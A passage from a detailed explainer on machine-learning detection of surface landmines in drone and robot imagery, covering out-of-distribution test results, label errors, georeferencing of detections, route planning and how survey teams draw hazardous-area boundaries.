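The finished detector then processes new pictures. Many YOLO versions shrink each picture to 640 pixels a side. A butterfly mine photographed from 12 metres up is 37 pixels long in a picture 5,000 pixels wide, and shrinking the picture would reduce it to fewer than 5, so software usually cuts large photographs into tiles. YOLOv8 lays grids of 80, 40 and 20 cells a side over each tile and proposes one box per cell, which makes 8,400 candidate boxes, each with a score for every mine type. The software discards the boxes that score below the threshold. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same mine, so the software keeps the highest-scoring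 one and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The operator sees the remaining boxes with their types and scores.

Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. DETR-family detectors predict a limited set of boxes at once and learn to produce one box per object, so they can skip the step that deletes duplicate boxes.

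Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, which is 2 × hits ÷ (marks + real targets). An extra mark with a probability *p* of being real adds, on average, 2*p* to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1. If the best F1 is 0.88, the best threshold for a well-calibrated detector is 0.44, and the software hides marks that have a 40 per cent chance of being a mine. F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so a threshold chosen this way can be far too high for a survey, where a miss does much more harm.

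### Why a random split overstates accuracy

Suppose a team flies over one test field, shuffles the photographs and puts 80 per cent of them in the training set. Survey photographs overlap, so each mine may appear in some 20 of them. The chance that a mine in a test photograph appears in no training photograph is then 0.2 to the power of 19, or practically zero. Even with three photographs per mine, 96 per cent of the test photographs show a mine that is also in the training set, on the same soil and in the same light. A high score on such a test shows that the detector can find those particular mines again. Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

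A fairer test uses places that were left out of the training data entirely. Papers call a test on data that resemble the training data "in-distribution" or IID, and a test on new places or conditions "out-of-distribution" (OOD) or "out-of-sample". Plainer names for these are familiar-ground and unfamiliar-ground tests.

In an early study of butterfly mines, *Applying deep learning to automate UAV-based detection of scatterable landmines* (2020), Baur, Steinberg and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on drone pictures at Binghamton University in New York State. It reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on partly withheld data but 71.5 per cent on fully withheld data, where the error rate was about forty times as high. It also did worse when soil or plants partly covered the mines. According to Steinberg, the first of two training runs used only 165 crops from six stitched pictures.

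Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) presented the method as an auxiliary tool for finding scattered mines. Steinberg's project page gives a later accuracy of 92.0 per cent, after the group added more pictures, kinds of ground and clutter. That figure could be a large improvement on 71.5 per cent or a decline from 99.3, depending on how much of the test ground the group withheld from training.

### SULAND_v2: trained in Italy, tested in the United States

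The most detailed test on unfamiliar ground is *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026), by the group that compared the hyperspectral methods. The group corrected the labels of SULAND, a dataset that Vivoli and colleagues released in 2024, and then trained 35 detector configurations on it. The dataset has 33,771 colour video frames from a camera on a ground robot, showing inert or surrogate PFM-1 and PMA-2 mines lying on the surface.

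| Part of the dataset | Folders of frames | Images | Images with a mine | Labelled mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, training | 34 | 22,756 | 6,272 | 6,714 |
| Italy, validation | 5 | 2,836 | 696 | 807 |
| Italy, test | 6 | 3,743 | 1,006 | 1,056 |
| United States, test | 10 | 4,436 | 3,586 | 3,856 |

The Italian frames show grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shade, with branches, walls and rocks nearby. Each folder of frames went entirely into either training or testing, which avoids the worst effect of a random split, but the Italian test frames still show the same kinds of place as the training frames. The American frames differ in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and the size and colour of the mines. Lekhak and colleagues trained every detector on the Italian frames only and set its threshold to the value that gave the best F1 on the Italian validation set. The table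 shows six of the 35 configurations.

| Detector | mAP@50, Italy | mAP@50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 | 401 |
| YOLO11-Large | 0.906 | 0.529 | 0.843 | 0.430 | 294 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 | 22 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.575 | 52 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 | 110 |
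| D-FINE-Large | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 171 |

All 35 configurations did worse on the unfamiliar ground in the United States than in Italy, and 31 of them found fewer than half of the labelled mines there. YOLOv12-Small, the best in Italy, missed 15% of the mines there and 60% in the United States. RF-DETR-Large, the best in the United States, ranked eighteenth in Italy, so a team choosing a detector by the Italian scores would not have picked it.

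Lekhak and colleagues say that their experiments do not isolate why some designs coped better. RF-DETR uses DINOv2, a network that learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures, which may have helped, but Faster R-CNN did well without it. Faster R-CNN processed larger images than the YOLO detectors, but RF-DETR processed smaller ones. Bigger networks were not reliably better either. In the United States, the largest YOLOv8 scored 0.480 and the medium one 0.486.

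The best score on the American frames probably overstates the detector's performance a little, because it is the highest of 35 results on the same pictures and part of it is likely to be luck. A team that picks RF-DETR-Large for that score would have to test it in a third place to know what to expect. Each configuration was also trained only once, with the same random seed, so the study does not measure how much scores vary from run to run.

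The choice of threshold accounts for some of the misses. RF-DETR-Large had an average precision of 0.799 but a recall of 0.675 at the chosen threshold. A detector's average precision can hardly exceed the highest recall it reaches at any threshold, so RF-DETR-Large would have found about 80 per cent of the mines at a lower threshold, with more false alarms. A team in a new place has no labelled pictures to help it work out how far to lower the threshold.

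On unfamiliar ground, many detectors lost more recall than precision. In the United States, about 98 per cent of the largest D-FINE model's marks were correct, but it found 36 per cent of the mines. Mines that look a little different from the training examples get lower scores and fall below the detection threshold, while the objects that still score highly are nearly all real mines. An operator who checked the marks would find almost all of them correct, but that would not show whether the detector was finding most of the mines.

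Even the precision figures are probably too high for a real survey, because about 81 per cent of the American frames contained a mine, compared with 27 per cent of the Italian test frames and a far smaller share in most surveys. With a recall of 0.675 and a precision of 0.883, RF-DETR-Large raised roughly 345 false alarms in 4,436 frames, or about 8 per 100. If only one frame in a hundred contained a mine and the false alarm rate stayed the same, 1,000 frames would yield about 7 hits and 78 false alarms, a precision of 8 per cent. The actual precision may be higher, because some of the false alarms were probably badly placed boxes or wrong mine types on frames that did contain a mine.

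Speed also limits the choice. If a survey produces 5,000 photographs and the software cuts each into 60 tiles, YOLOv12-Small would need about 12 minutes to process the whole set and RF-DETR-Large almost four hours. These estimates use the speeds in the table, which were measured on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A humanitarian team can run the slower model overnight. Army engineers who need a route within minutes may not have time for it, even though they are more likely to be on ground that nobody has photographed for training.

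Lekhak and colleagues propose running a fast detector first, then passing the doubtful cases to a more robust detector or a human analyst. They did not test this arrangement. If the second step checks only the locations marked by the first, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a mine that the fast detector missed, so the fast detector would have to run at a very low threshold.

All these figures come from a robot's camera close to the ground, and they cover only two mine types and one change of country. Terrain, plants, light and viewpoint changed together, so nobody can tell from the data which of them lowered performance. A drone at 12 metres records far fewer pixels per mine, and results may differ for other ordnance.

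### Errors in the labels

Before training, Lekhak and colleagues checked the original SULAND labels frame by frame and found seven kinds of error. Some visible mines had no box, particularly in the first frames after they came into view. Some boxes stayed in place after the mine had left the picture. Others were badly placed, covered a marker or sticker instead of the mine, or surrounded a blurred shape. A half-hidden mine might have a box in one frame and none in a very similar one. In the American part of the dataset, the codes for the two mine types were swapped.

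The group then relabelled the entire dataset by hand, and three reviewers voted on each change. The number of boxes rose from 10,843 to 12,433, but the total changes were much larger than this net increase. In the Italian training part alone, the group added 3,134 boxes and removed 1,930. A box counted as kept if its old and new versions overlapped by at least half, so a box that the group moved a long way probably counts as both a removal and an addition. At least 1,038 training images originally labelled as empty contained a visible mine.

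By the same half-overlap standard, the old labels marked only 51 per cent of the mines in the Italian parts, and 62 per cent of the old boxes were correct. Detectors had been scored against these labels, although a detector with the same figures would do badly in any of these tests.

To measure the effect, Lekhak and colleagues trained five sizes of YOLOv8 on each set of labels and scored every detector against both sets. The table gives the mean mAP@50 over the five sizes, in per cent. All rows use the same images.

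| Training labels | Labels used for scoring | Italy, test | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 69.4 | 10.1 |
| Original | Corrected | 60.4 | 38.4 |
| Corrected | Original | 43.0 | 10.5 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 87.5 | 42.9 |

Correcting both the training and the scoring labels raised the Italian score by 14.6 to 19.6 points, depending on the size of the detector. The last two rows show the same detector making the same marks, which scored 43.0 in Italy against the old labels and 87.5 against the new ones. Many of its correct marks counted as false alarms because the old labels had no box there, or had one in slightly the wrong place.

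The low American scores had a simpler cause. The Italian labels used code 0 for the PFM-1 butterfly mine and code 1 for the PMA-2, while the American labels reversed the codes. When a detector correctly marked a PFM-1, the evaluation program compared it with a label for a PMA-2 and recorded both a false alarm and a miss. The score was not zero, presumably because the detectors sometimes confused the two types, and the reversed codes turned those mistakes into hits. Swapping the codes back, with no other change, raised the mean score for detectors trained on the original labels from 10.1 to 35.0.

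Judged by the original American labels, detectors trained in Italy seemed nearly useless in the United States. With the label codes corrected, they still lose about half of their score, which is a serious but different weakness. An operator would hardly have noticed the confusion over codes, because a mark on a PFM-1 is useful even if the software calls it a PMA-2.

Lekhak and colleagues describe the corrected labels as more consistent, not error-free, and suggest that future versions measure how often independent labellers agree. A detector trained on one group's labels also learns that group's habits, such as how much of a half-hidden mine must be visible before they draw a box around it. Some of the 87.5 may come from habits that the training and test labels share. The problem is harder on a real minefield, where nobody knows where all the mines are, so the labels can include only the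 ones people found.

### The Binghamton butterfly-mine detector of 2026

Six years after the 99.3 per cent result, Binghamton researchers returned to the PFM-1 with a new detector and a stricter test. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (*Geomatics*, 2026), Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin trained two versions of YOLOv11. They trained one on images of the mine and of empty ground, and the other on those images plus COCO, to help it distinguish the mine from ordinary objects.

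The cybersecurity company Red Sky Alliance summarizes the paper in *Detecting plastic butterfly landmines from the air* and reports that the software was trained on more than 5,800 pictures of an inert mine. The researchers took them with consumer drones and smartphones on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and dead leaves. To test the software on unfamiliar ground, they took new pictures of the inert mine and 3D-printed copies at other sites and with other cameras. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports the results for each version in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*.

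| Training pictures | Precision, familiar | Recall, familiar | Precision, new pictures | Recall, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFM-1 only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
| PFM-1 and COCO | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

The detectors missed at least three in four mines in the new pictures. The abstract of the *Geomatics* paper gives the same out-of-sample ranges as the table. For familiar ground, it reports a precision of 78 to 91 per cent and a recall of 76 to 88 per cent against validation data. These ranges differ from the table's, probably because the table's figures for familiar ground come from a separate test set.

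The version trained with COCO found fewer mines in the new pictures than the version trained on PFM-1 pictures alone, although Red Sky Alliance describes the COCO version as modestly better on them. For every 100 mines, the COCO version would find 14 and raise 3 or 4 false alarms, while the PFM-1 version would find 24 and raise about 8. In almost any survey, finding ten more mines is worth about five more false alarms. A lower threshold on the COCO version might have given a similar result.

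Recall in the Binghamton test was even lower than in the SULAND_v2 test, where the five sizes of YOLO11 found between 28 and 43 per cent of the mines in the American frames. The two studies used different cameras, distances and places, so the difference in recall between them means little. But in both, the same detector family lost about half its recall or more on new ground. Precision stayed higher in the Binghamton test, at 74 to 80 per cent, than on the American frames, where it fell from around 90 per cent to between 41 and 66 per cent.

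Thomas Pingel, one of the paper's authors, told Rock-Torcivia that without out-of-sample tests it is "easy to get numbers in the 80 or 90 percent range". Rock-Torcivia points to the same problem in other fields. Researchers at Caltech found in 2018 that animal-spotting programs worked very well at the camera sites used for training but poorly at new ones. In a study of 86 deep-learning programs for radiology, 81 per cent lost accuracy on outside data.

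### Several views of the same mine

Many systems stitch drone photographs into one large picture and search that. Karwandyar and colleagues instead ran the detector on the separate photographs, which saves computing time, avoids the blurring that stitching can cause, and gives the detector several chances to find each mine. Their software calculates the ground position of each detection from the drone's height, heading and field of view, with an average error of about 1.75 metres according to Red Sky Alliance.

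The paper's title mentions several views, but its abstract reports no gain in recall from them. If recall in one photograph is 24 per cent and misses are independent, five photographs would find 1 − 0.76⁵, or 75 per cent, of the mines. If recall is 14 per cent, they would find 53 per cent. Real misses are not independent, because a mine that blends into the soil in one photograph usually blends into it in the next. In the worst case, the extra photographs add nothing. They help most when a leaf or glare hides the mine from only one angle.

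Repeated views also add false alarms, since every photograph can produce new ones. Software could remove some by keeping only objects marked in two or more photographs, but it would first have to determine which marks belong to the same object. With a location error of 1.75 metres, the map can show one mine twice or combine two mines that are a metre apart.

Karwandyar and colleagues support using the method for first-pass sweeps during non-technical survey. Binghamton University (2026) quotes Karwandyar as saying that such a pass determines whether a place is potentially a suspected hazardous area. This does not require the detector to find every mine. If it has an independent 14 per cent chance of finding each visible mine, its chance of finding at least one is 95 per cent in a field with 20 visible mines, but only 53 per cent in a field with 5. The detector can therefore help to reveal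 a dense scatter of butterfly mines, but a sweep that finds no mines is poor grounds for cancelling a field.

The paper concludes that out-of-sample tests are critical for judging whether a detection system is ready for the field. Co-author Alex Nikulin was more confident in the university's release, saying "we know this will work in the context of the field". The measured recall does not yet justify that confidence. The test sites were also fairly easy, and Red Sky Alliance names dense plants, rubble and partial burial as conditions that could lower detection further.

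### Copies, training mines and real ones

Researchers train and test detectors on inert mines or replicas for safety. A 3D-printed replica of the PFM-1 mine costs roughly a dollar in plastic, so a team can scatter dozens of them. The Binghamton researchers compared their replicas with a 3D scan of an inert PFM-1 and painted them to match.

The detector still performed better on replicas than on inert mines. Rock-Torcivia reports precision, recall and mAP of 75 to 80 per cent on replicas, and 60 to 70 per cent on inert mines. These figures must come from an easier test than the full set of new pictures, where recall was at most 24 per cent. Karwandyar and colleagues suggest that the paint did not match perfectly, or that the detector reacted to a Cyrillic letter cut into one wing of an inert mine to show that it is for training. The letter explains the result only if most of the mines used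 to train the detector lacked it. If the detector had learned mainly from marked examples, as Red Sky Alliance's account implies, the letter should have made inert mines easier to find than replicas.

A detector can come to depend on a detail that no live mine has. The labels in SULAND that covered stickers and ground markers created the same risk. Live mines also have features that copies lack, such as faded paint, cracked casings, dried mud and grass growing through the wings. A detector trained on clean copies may give such a mine a low score, but neither the Binghamton test nor SULAND_v2 measured the size of this effect.

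### Retraining for a new place

When a model will be used in a new place, developers can train it further on pictures from there. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, from the British government's defence research laboratory, Dstl, says that a trial with British Army bomb-disposal engineers, using dozens of replica mines and munitions, showed that models can be rapidly retrained for new threats and environments. It gives no accuracy figures from before or after retraining, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

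Retraining needs labelled pictures from the new place. A team can lay replicas there, which requires safe ground of the same kind, or it can use the marks that operators confirm as they work. Confirmed marks take little extra work to collect and show real mines in their real condition, but they leave out every mine that both the detector and the operator missed. Those mines stay in the pictures unlabelled and are treated as background, like the unlabelled mines in SULAND. Retraining then lowers the detector's scores for the kinds of mine it was already missing. To prevent this, someone has to search the unmarked parts of the pictures by hand before the pictures go into the training set.

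## From detected objects to a map of hazardous land

A detector draws boxes on photographs, but a survey team needs a boundary on a map and an army engineer needs a route. To produce either, people or software must choose which boxes to keep, work out where each object lies on the ground, recognise repeated sightings of the same object and judge how far the danger extends beyond the objects found.

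### How many marks to check

Suppose a survey of one square kilometre produces 60,000 photographs, roughly what a Mavic 3E would take from 15 metres with the overlap that Baur and Nitsche used, and 50 of them show a mine. The detector marks 67.5 per cent of these, the recall of RF-DETR-Large on the American frames, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. The operator receives about 34 true marks and 600 false ones, so one mark in 19 is real. Better recall would hardly change this, because even a detector that found all 50 would raise 600 false alarms. For half the marks to be real at the same recall, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 1,800 photographs.

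Precision is higher where mines are common. *Optimal obstacle placement with disambiguations* (2012) uses COBRA, a US Navy data set from multispectral images of a minefield. Of its 39 possible mines, 12 are real and 27 are harmless clutter, a precision of 31 per cent.

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The middle row of the next table shows the survey above. The other rows use invented rates. The high threshold has 50 per cent recall and a 0.2 per cent false alarm rate, and the low threshold has 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate. The last three columns give the total loss from misses and false alarms, measured in needless checks.

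| Threshold | Mine photographs found | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss equals 10 checks | Cost if it equals 100 | Cost if it equals 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 25 | 120 | 370 | 2,620 | 25,120 |
| Middle | 34 | 16 | 600 | 760 | 2,200 | 16,600 |
| Low | 45 | 5 | 6,000 | 6,050 | 6,500 | 11,000 |

The high threshold is best when a miss is as bad as 10 needless checks, the middle one when it is as bad as 100, and the low one when it is as bad as 1,000. The best choice changes at about 50 needless checks and again at about 500.

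Limited time can override this calculation. At 10 seconds a mark, checking the three lists takes about 25 minutes, 1 hour 45 minutes, and 17 hours. An engineer with half an hour can finish only the shortest list, however bad a miss would be. A humanitarian team can check the longest list on screen and be more selective about where to send deminers. Each false alarm takes far more work in the field. Gelenbe and Koçak (2000), in *Area-Based Results for Mine Detection*, note that false alarms may largely determine the cost and length of a search, because each can lead to digging or further sensor tests.

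The 50 photographs might show only two or three mines, because they overlap so much that each mine appears in about 20 of them. To count the mines, the team has to work out where each mark lies on the ground.

### From a pixel to a position

The simplest method gives each mine the GPS position of the drone that photographed it. This works only when the drone is directly overhead. If a drone flying at a height of 12 metres photographs a mine 30 degrees from the vertical, the mine is almost 7 metres from the point below the drone.

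Steckenrider, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Traversal*, developed a more exact method at West Point, the US Army's military academy. It needs the drone's position and orientation, the camera's focal length *f* and the object's position on the camera's sensor, (*x*ₚ, *y*ₚ). The last two give a direction, **p** = (*x*ₚ/*f*, *y*ₚ/*f*, 1). A rotation matrix **R**, which describes how the drone is turned and tilted, converts this direction from the camera's axes to the ground's. The software then extends a line from the drone in that direction until it meets the ground:

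**x**ₜ = **x**_d − (*z*_d / **R**₃**p**) **Rp**

Here **x**ₜ is the mine's position, **x**_d is the drone's position, *z*_d is the drone's height and **R**₃ is the third row of **R**. **R**₃**p** is therefore the vertical part of the direction. If the drone is level at a height of 12 metres and the object appears at *x*ₚ/*f* = 0.5, the mine lies 6 metres to one side of the drone.

Each input has some error. The drone's autopilot runs a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines GPS and motion readings and estimates its own uncertainty, and it supplies the errors in the drone's position. Steckenrider and colleagues set the errors in orientation and pixel position themselves, since both are hard to measure. They combine everything in a covariance matrix **Σ**, a table of how large the errors are and how they vary together, and calculate the uncertainty of the mine's position as

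**Σ**ₜ = **JΣJ**ᵀ

The matrix **J** holds the rates at which the calculated position changes with each input. For example, if the line of sight is at an angle θ from the vertical and the drone's height is *h*, the mine lies *h* tan θ to the side, and a small error in the angle shifts its calculated position by *h*/cos²θ times that error in radians. At 12 metres, a tilt error of 2 degrees shifts the calculated position by 42 cm for a mine directly below the drone and by 84 cm for a mine at 45 degrees. At 60 metres, the same error shifts it by 2.1 metres for a mine directly below.

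### Adding up the sightings

Software usually merges sightings that lie within a set distance of each other, whereas Steckenrider and colleagues never decide which sightings belong together. They turn each of the *N* sightings into a bell-shaped hill, centred on the estimated position and as wide as its uncertainty, and add the hills:

*p*(**x**) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 𝒩(**x**; **x**ᵢ, **Σ**ᵢ)

Here 𝒩 is the normal distribution, and **x**ᵢ and **Σ**ᵢ are the position and uncertainty of sighting *i*. All hills have the same volume, so a more precise sighting makes a taller, narrower hill. A sighting with an error of half a metre makes a hill 16 times as high as a sighting with an error of 2 metres does.

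The total volume under the density surface is always 1, whether the field holds one mine or a hundred. The map therefore shows where the detections are concentrated, not the probability that a particular square metre holds a mine. To calculate that probability, the software would also need the number of mines and the detector's miss rate.

An object's height on the map also depends on how often the detector marks it. Steckenrider and colleagues count this as an advantage, because repeated true detections outweigh a stray false one. But frequent detections of other mines can also outweigh a half-hidden mine, because a mine marked in 2 frames out of 20 gets a tenth of the weight of one marked in all 20. A stone that looks like a mine from every angle gains weight with each frame.

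To find a route, the software adds a slope that falls towards the exit, then traces a path downhill step by step. The hills push the path away from likely mines. If the path gets stuck in a hollow, the software places an imaginary mine there to push it out. The procedure does not set a minimum distance from a mine.

### How West Point tested the method

Steckenrider and colleagues first simulated a 50-by-50-metre field with 100 mines, each 32 cm wide, and a drone at 7 metres. They ran 25 missions with different levels of error and planned 200 paths across each field. The average closest approach to a mine ranged from 0.24 to 1.43 metres, and paths were on average at most 15 per cent longer than a straight line. A truck 2.5 metres wide on a path that passed 1.43 metres from a mine's centre would clear the mine by about 2 cm. The paths could not have stayed much farther from the mines, because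 in a field this dense a mine's nearest neighbour is only about 2.5 metres away on average.

Errors in the drone's orientation mattered more than errors in pixel position. Paths stayed farthest from the mines when orientation errors were moderate. Small errors made the hills so narrow that paths ran close to the mines, while large errors blurred the hills together until they no longer guided the path. Steckenrider and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the assumed orientation error to suit route planning. This hardly changes the estimated positions, but the width of a hill then no longer measures how uncertain a position is, and a soldier who reads it that way could be misled.

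For the flight tests, Steckenrider and colleagues put a webcam on a quadcopter and used 16 orange traffic cones as mines. The drone circled a single cone, then flew over the whole field in parallel lines and in a looping curve. Sightings closer to the true position generally got higher certainty, as intended. In the parallel-line flight, the whole map was shifted slightly to the north-west, probably because the GPS antenna and the camera were mounted apart on the drone, which always faced the same way. Averaging more sightings cannot remove this shift, because they all share it. The looping flight spent more time over one cone at the edge, which produced a higher peak there on the map. They present the results as maps and give no average position error for the flights.

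The method assumes that objects have been detected correctly. The software recognised the cones by their bright colour, which is far easier than finding a mud-covered PFM-1, and the formulas include neither the detector's confidence score nor its miss rate. They also assume flat ground. With the camera angled at 45 degrees, a half-metre rise in the ground makes the calculated position wrong by half a metre.

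West Point cadets flew a later version on 15 April 2026, with a swarm of drones and a detector trained on landmines. In *West Point Swarm Trooper research advances autonomous landmine detection*, Garcia (2026) reports that a soldier marks a search area on a mobile device, the drones plan their own flights, and the device displays the heat map. The cadets also switched to a camera that exposes the whole picture at once, because the earlier one distorted images during fast flight. Garcia gives no figures for mines found, false alarms or position errors, so the flights do not yet show how well the method works with a real detector.

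### Clusters and rows

A survey team also wants to know whether the detected objects form a minefield. *Modeling and performance estimation for airborne minefield detection system* (Agarwal, 2007) describes the usual process as looking for mine-like objects and then for minefield-like patterns among them. Agarwal scored simulated systems separately on detecting mines and detecting minefields, because a system can do well on one and poorly on the other.

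In the illustrative survey above, 600 false alarms over a square kilometre average 6 per hectare. If they fall at random, about one hectare in 700 will contain 15 or more. A hectare with 20 visible mines has around 20 marks, about 13 of them real, and stands out clearly even though the detector missed a third of the mines. A hectare with 5 visible mines has only 9 or 10 marks, and about 15% of mine-free hectares have at least 9. In practice, false alarms also gather on stony patches and rubbish heaps, which makes harmless clusters more common than this calculation suggests.

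Counting only the marks above a threshold discards the evidence from weaker ones. Elkins, Conrath and Earp (1995), in *Detection of random minefields in clutter*, derived a test for scattered minefields based on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with and without a minefield. Suppose a mine is twice as likely as clutter to produce each of ten faint marks. A strict threshold would discard all ten, but together they are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if all are mines as if all are clutter. This calculation assumes that the marks are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, they came from ten stones of the same kind.

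When mines are laid in rows, their layout provides more evidence. Walsh and Raftery (2002), in *Detecting Mines in Minefields With Linear Characteristics*, decide which marks are mines by assuming that the rows are roughly parallel. Lake, Sadler and Casey (1997), in *Detecting regularity in minefields using collinearity and a modified Euclidean algorithm*, use the spacing between marks along a line. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides a set of numbers exactly, and the modified version tolerates small errors. If the gaps between four successive marks are 12, 18 and 30 metres, the common spacing is 6 metres. The line then has 11 positions, and the 7 without a mark are places to look for missed mines. The method can also discard lines whose marks are irregularly spaced or whose spacing does not fit known minelaying practice.

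This needs accurate positions. The Binghamton system's reported average error is 1.75 metres, so the measured gap between two marks would typically be off by about 2 metres, a third of the spacing in this example.

A known pattern can also mislead, because a real mine that lies off the row looks like clutter to software or an operator expecting rows. Butterfly mines land in a roughly elliptical patch rather than in rows. De Smet and co-workers at Binghamton and Columbia universities wanted to find individual PFM-1 butterfly mines to estimate how such a patch is oriented and whether several patches overlap.

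In a thesis at Virginia Tech, Chamberlayne mapped likely minefield locations with 91 per cent accuracy against known training minefields at two US Army centres. That figure means little unless we know how much land the map shaded as likely, since a map that shaded everything would include every minefield. The map may also be less accurate in war, because soldiers in retreat may not follow doctrine as closely as soldiers laying training minefields.

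### Finding the field without finding every mine

One confirmed mine can be enough to classify a field as hazardous. If recall is 0.675 and misses are independent, the chance of missing all *n* visible mines is 0.325ⁿ, shown in the second column of this illustrative table.

| Visible mines in the field | All missed, independent misses | All missed, half the fields overgrown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 32.5% |
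| 3 | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Misses in one field are not independent, because the same grass, mud, light and type of mine affect all of them. The last column assumes that half the fields are open, with a recall of 95 per cent, and half are overgrown, with a recall of 40 per cent. Average recall is still 67.5 per cent, but the chance of missing all five mines is more than ten times as high as it would be if misses were independent. Almost all of that risk lies in the overgrown fields, where the chance of missing all five is 7.8 per cent.

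### Drawing the boundary

Finding a mine shows that a field is dangerous but not where the danger ends. GICHD's *A Guide to Non-Technical Survey* (2019) tells teams to trace the boundary from the available evidence, record it by GPS and mark a reference point that others can find again. The GPS unit and the map must use the same datum, the model of the Earth to which coordinates refer, because a mismatch can shift a boundary by a hundred metres or more. A team can record a single item as a spot task for disposal experts instead of drawing a boundary polygon, but this makes sense only if the item is a stray and not the visible edge of a minefield.

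As an illustration, a detector with a recall of 67.5 per cent searches a row of mines 10 metres apart, and the team draws the boundary 50 metres beyond the last mine detected. A mine lies outside the boundary only if the detector missed the last six mines, which has a chance of about 0.1 per cent. If the mines are 30 metres apart, missing the last two is enough, and the chance is 10.6 per cent. A fixed buffer therefore protects much better against missed mines in dense rows than in sparse ones. If the row runs into tall grass, the detector may miss every mine at that end, and the buffer may fail at any spacing.

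False alarms push the boundary outwards. If an operator accepts a false mark 100 metres from one side of a square one-hectare minefield and stretches the polygon to include it, the polygon grows by half a hectare before the team adds any buffer.

Detections are only part of the evidence. GICHD advises teams that find a military position to consider which side the enemy was most likely to approach from, since soldiers are more likely to have mined that side. A team can also divide an area into zones when, for example, tripwire mines lie in one part and anti-vehicle mines in another. Further survey usually shrinks a hazardous area, but GICHD warns that new evidence can make the confirmed area larger than the suspected one.

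### Ground without marks

For ground where the detector marked nothing, *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) gives a formula that updates the probability for each cell of a map. If the probability that a cell holds a target is *p* before the search, the miss rate is *e*_d and the false-alarm rate is *e*_f, then after an empty search it becomes

*e*_d *p* / (*e*_d *p* + (1 − *e*_f)(1 − *p*))

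Suppose a cell has a 10 per cent chance of holding a mine and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the detector marks nothing there, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent on open ground with a miss rate of 5 per cent, but only to 6.3 per cent on overgrown ground with a miss rate of 60 per cent. The camera marks a cell with a buried mine no more often than an empty one, so the miss rate for buried mines is 99 per cent and the chance stays at 10 per cent. A search that finds nothing reduces the chance to zero only if the detector never misses a mine.

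The drone system was built to search for a single target, so ruling out one cell makes every other cell more likely to contain it. But mines come in groups, so an empty cell is slight evidence that its neighbours are empty too.

A map of the remaining danger therefore needs the miss rate at each place. Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors (2021), in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, produce such a map for sea mines. They divide the seabed into cells of 2 by 2 metres and use software to estimate the detection and false-alarm rates in each cell from the sonar data. They then colour each cell by the resulting probability that a mine remains. Navies have traditionally reported only the average for the whole area, called the percentage clearance, which can hide large local differences. Suppose that an area contains 128 mines, half in a part where the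 search finds 95 per cent of them and half in a part where it finds 40 per cent. If the navy destroys every mine it finds, about 3 remain in the first part and 38 in the second, but the percentage clearance for the whole area is 67.5.

Hammond and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. On land, a similar map could use the vegetation model of Baur, Dewey and colleagues to set lower limits on the local miss rates.

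*Technical Note 07.11/03*, the UN guidance on all reasonable effort, recommends that national standards state specific criteria for cancelling land. In some countries, according to GICHD, a team can consider cancelling an area only after farmers have ploughed it for at least three years without finding anything. Teams should also record how deep people have dug, how heavily they have used the land and for how long. Ploughing disturbs the soil layer where a PMA-2 would lie, so years of ploughing can provide evidence about buried mines that a camera cannot.

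## How well people find mines in aerial images

The formula for ground without marks applies to a human searcher as well as to a detector, provided that someone has measured how often the searcher misses a mine. That miss rate is also the standard for judging the software. A detector that misses 30 per cent of mines is better than a person who misses 40 per cent but worse than one who misses 10 per cent. The main experiments on people searching aerial images for mines date from 2005 and tested people under conditions in which misses are least likely.

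### The analyst's task

A 20-megapixel photograph has about ten times as many pixels as an ordinary office screen, so an analyst searching it by hand at full size has to look through about ten screens. AWS, the Amazon business whose servers run SpotlightAI, reports that analysts at Norwegian People's Aid took 3 to 4 minutes per image, or about 20 seconds per screen.

DroneXL (2024) reports Baur's estimate of how long it takes to search aerial photographs for mines by eye. He assumes 60,000 photographs per square kilometre and 3 minutes per photograph, so one person would need 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work, to search each square kilometre. For all the suspected land in Ukraine, he estimates more than 500 million person-hours. Baur's company, Safe Pro AI, sells SpotlightAI, so he benefits from a high estimate.

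The estimate includes every photograph, although each spot appears in about 20 of them. About 3,000 photographs would cover a square kilometre once, and an analyst could search those in 150 hours but would lose the other viewing angles. Survey teams also do not need to photograph land that they can rule out from interviews and records. Even so, at 150 hours per square kilometre, searching the 132,000 km² that Ukraine lists as potentially dangerous would take about 20 million hours.

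AWS says the software cut analysis time to a fifth of a second per image. This is the program's processing time and excludes the time an operator spends checking the marks.

Analysts spend most of their time searching photographs that show no mines. In the illustrative survey above, 50 of the 60,000 photographs show a mine, so an analyst who searches 160 a day would come to one about every seven or eight working days.

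### The Missouri-Rolla experiments

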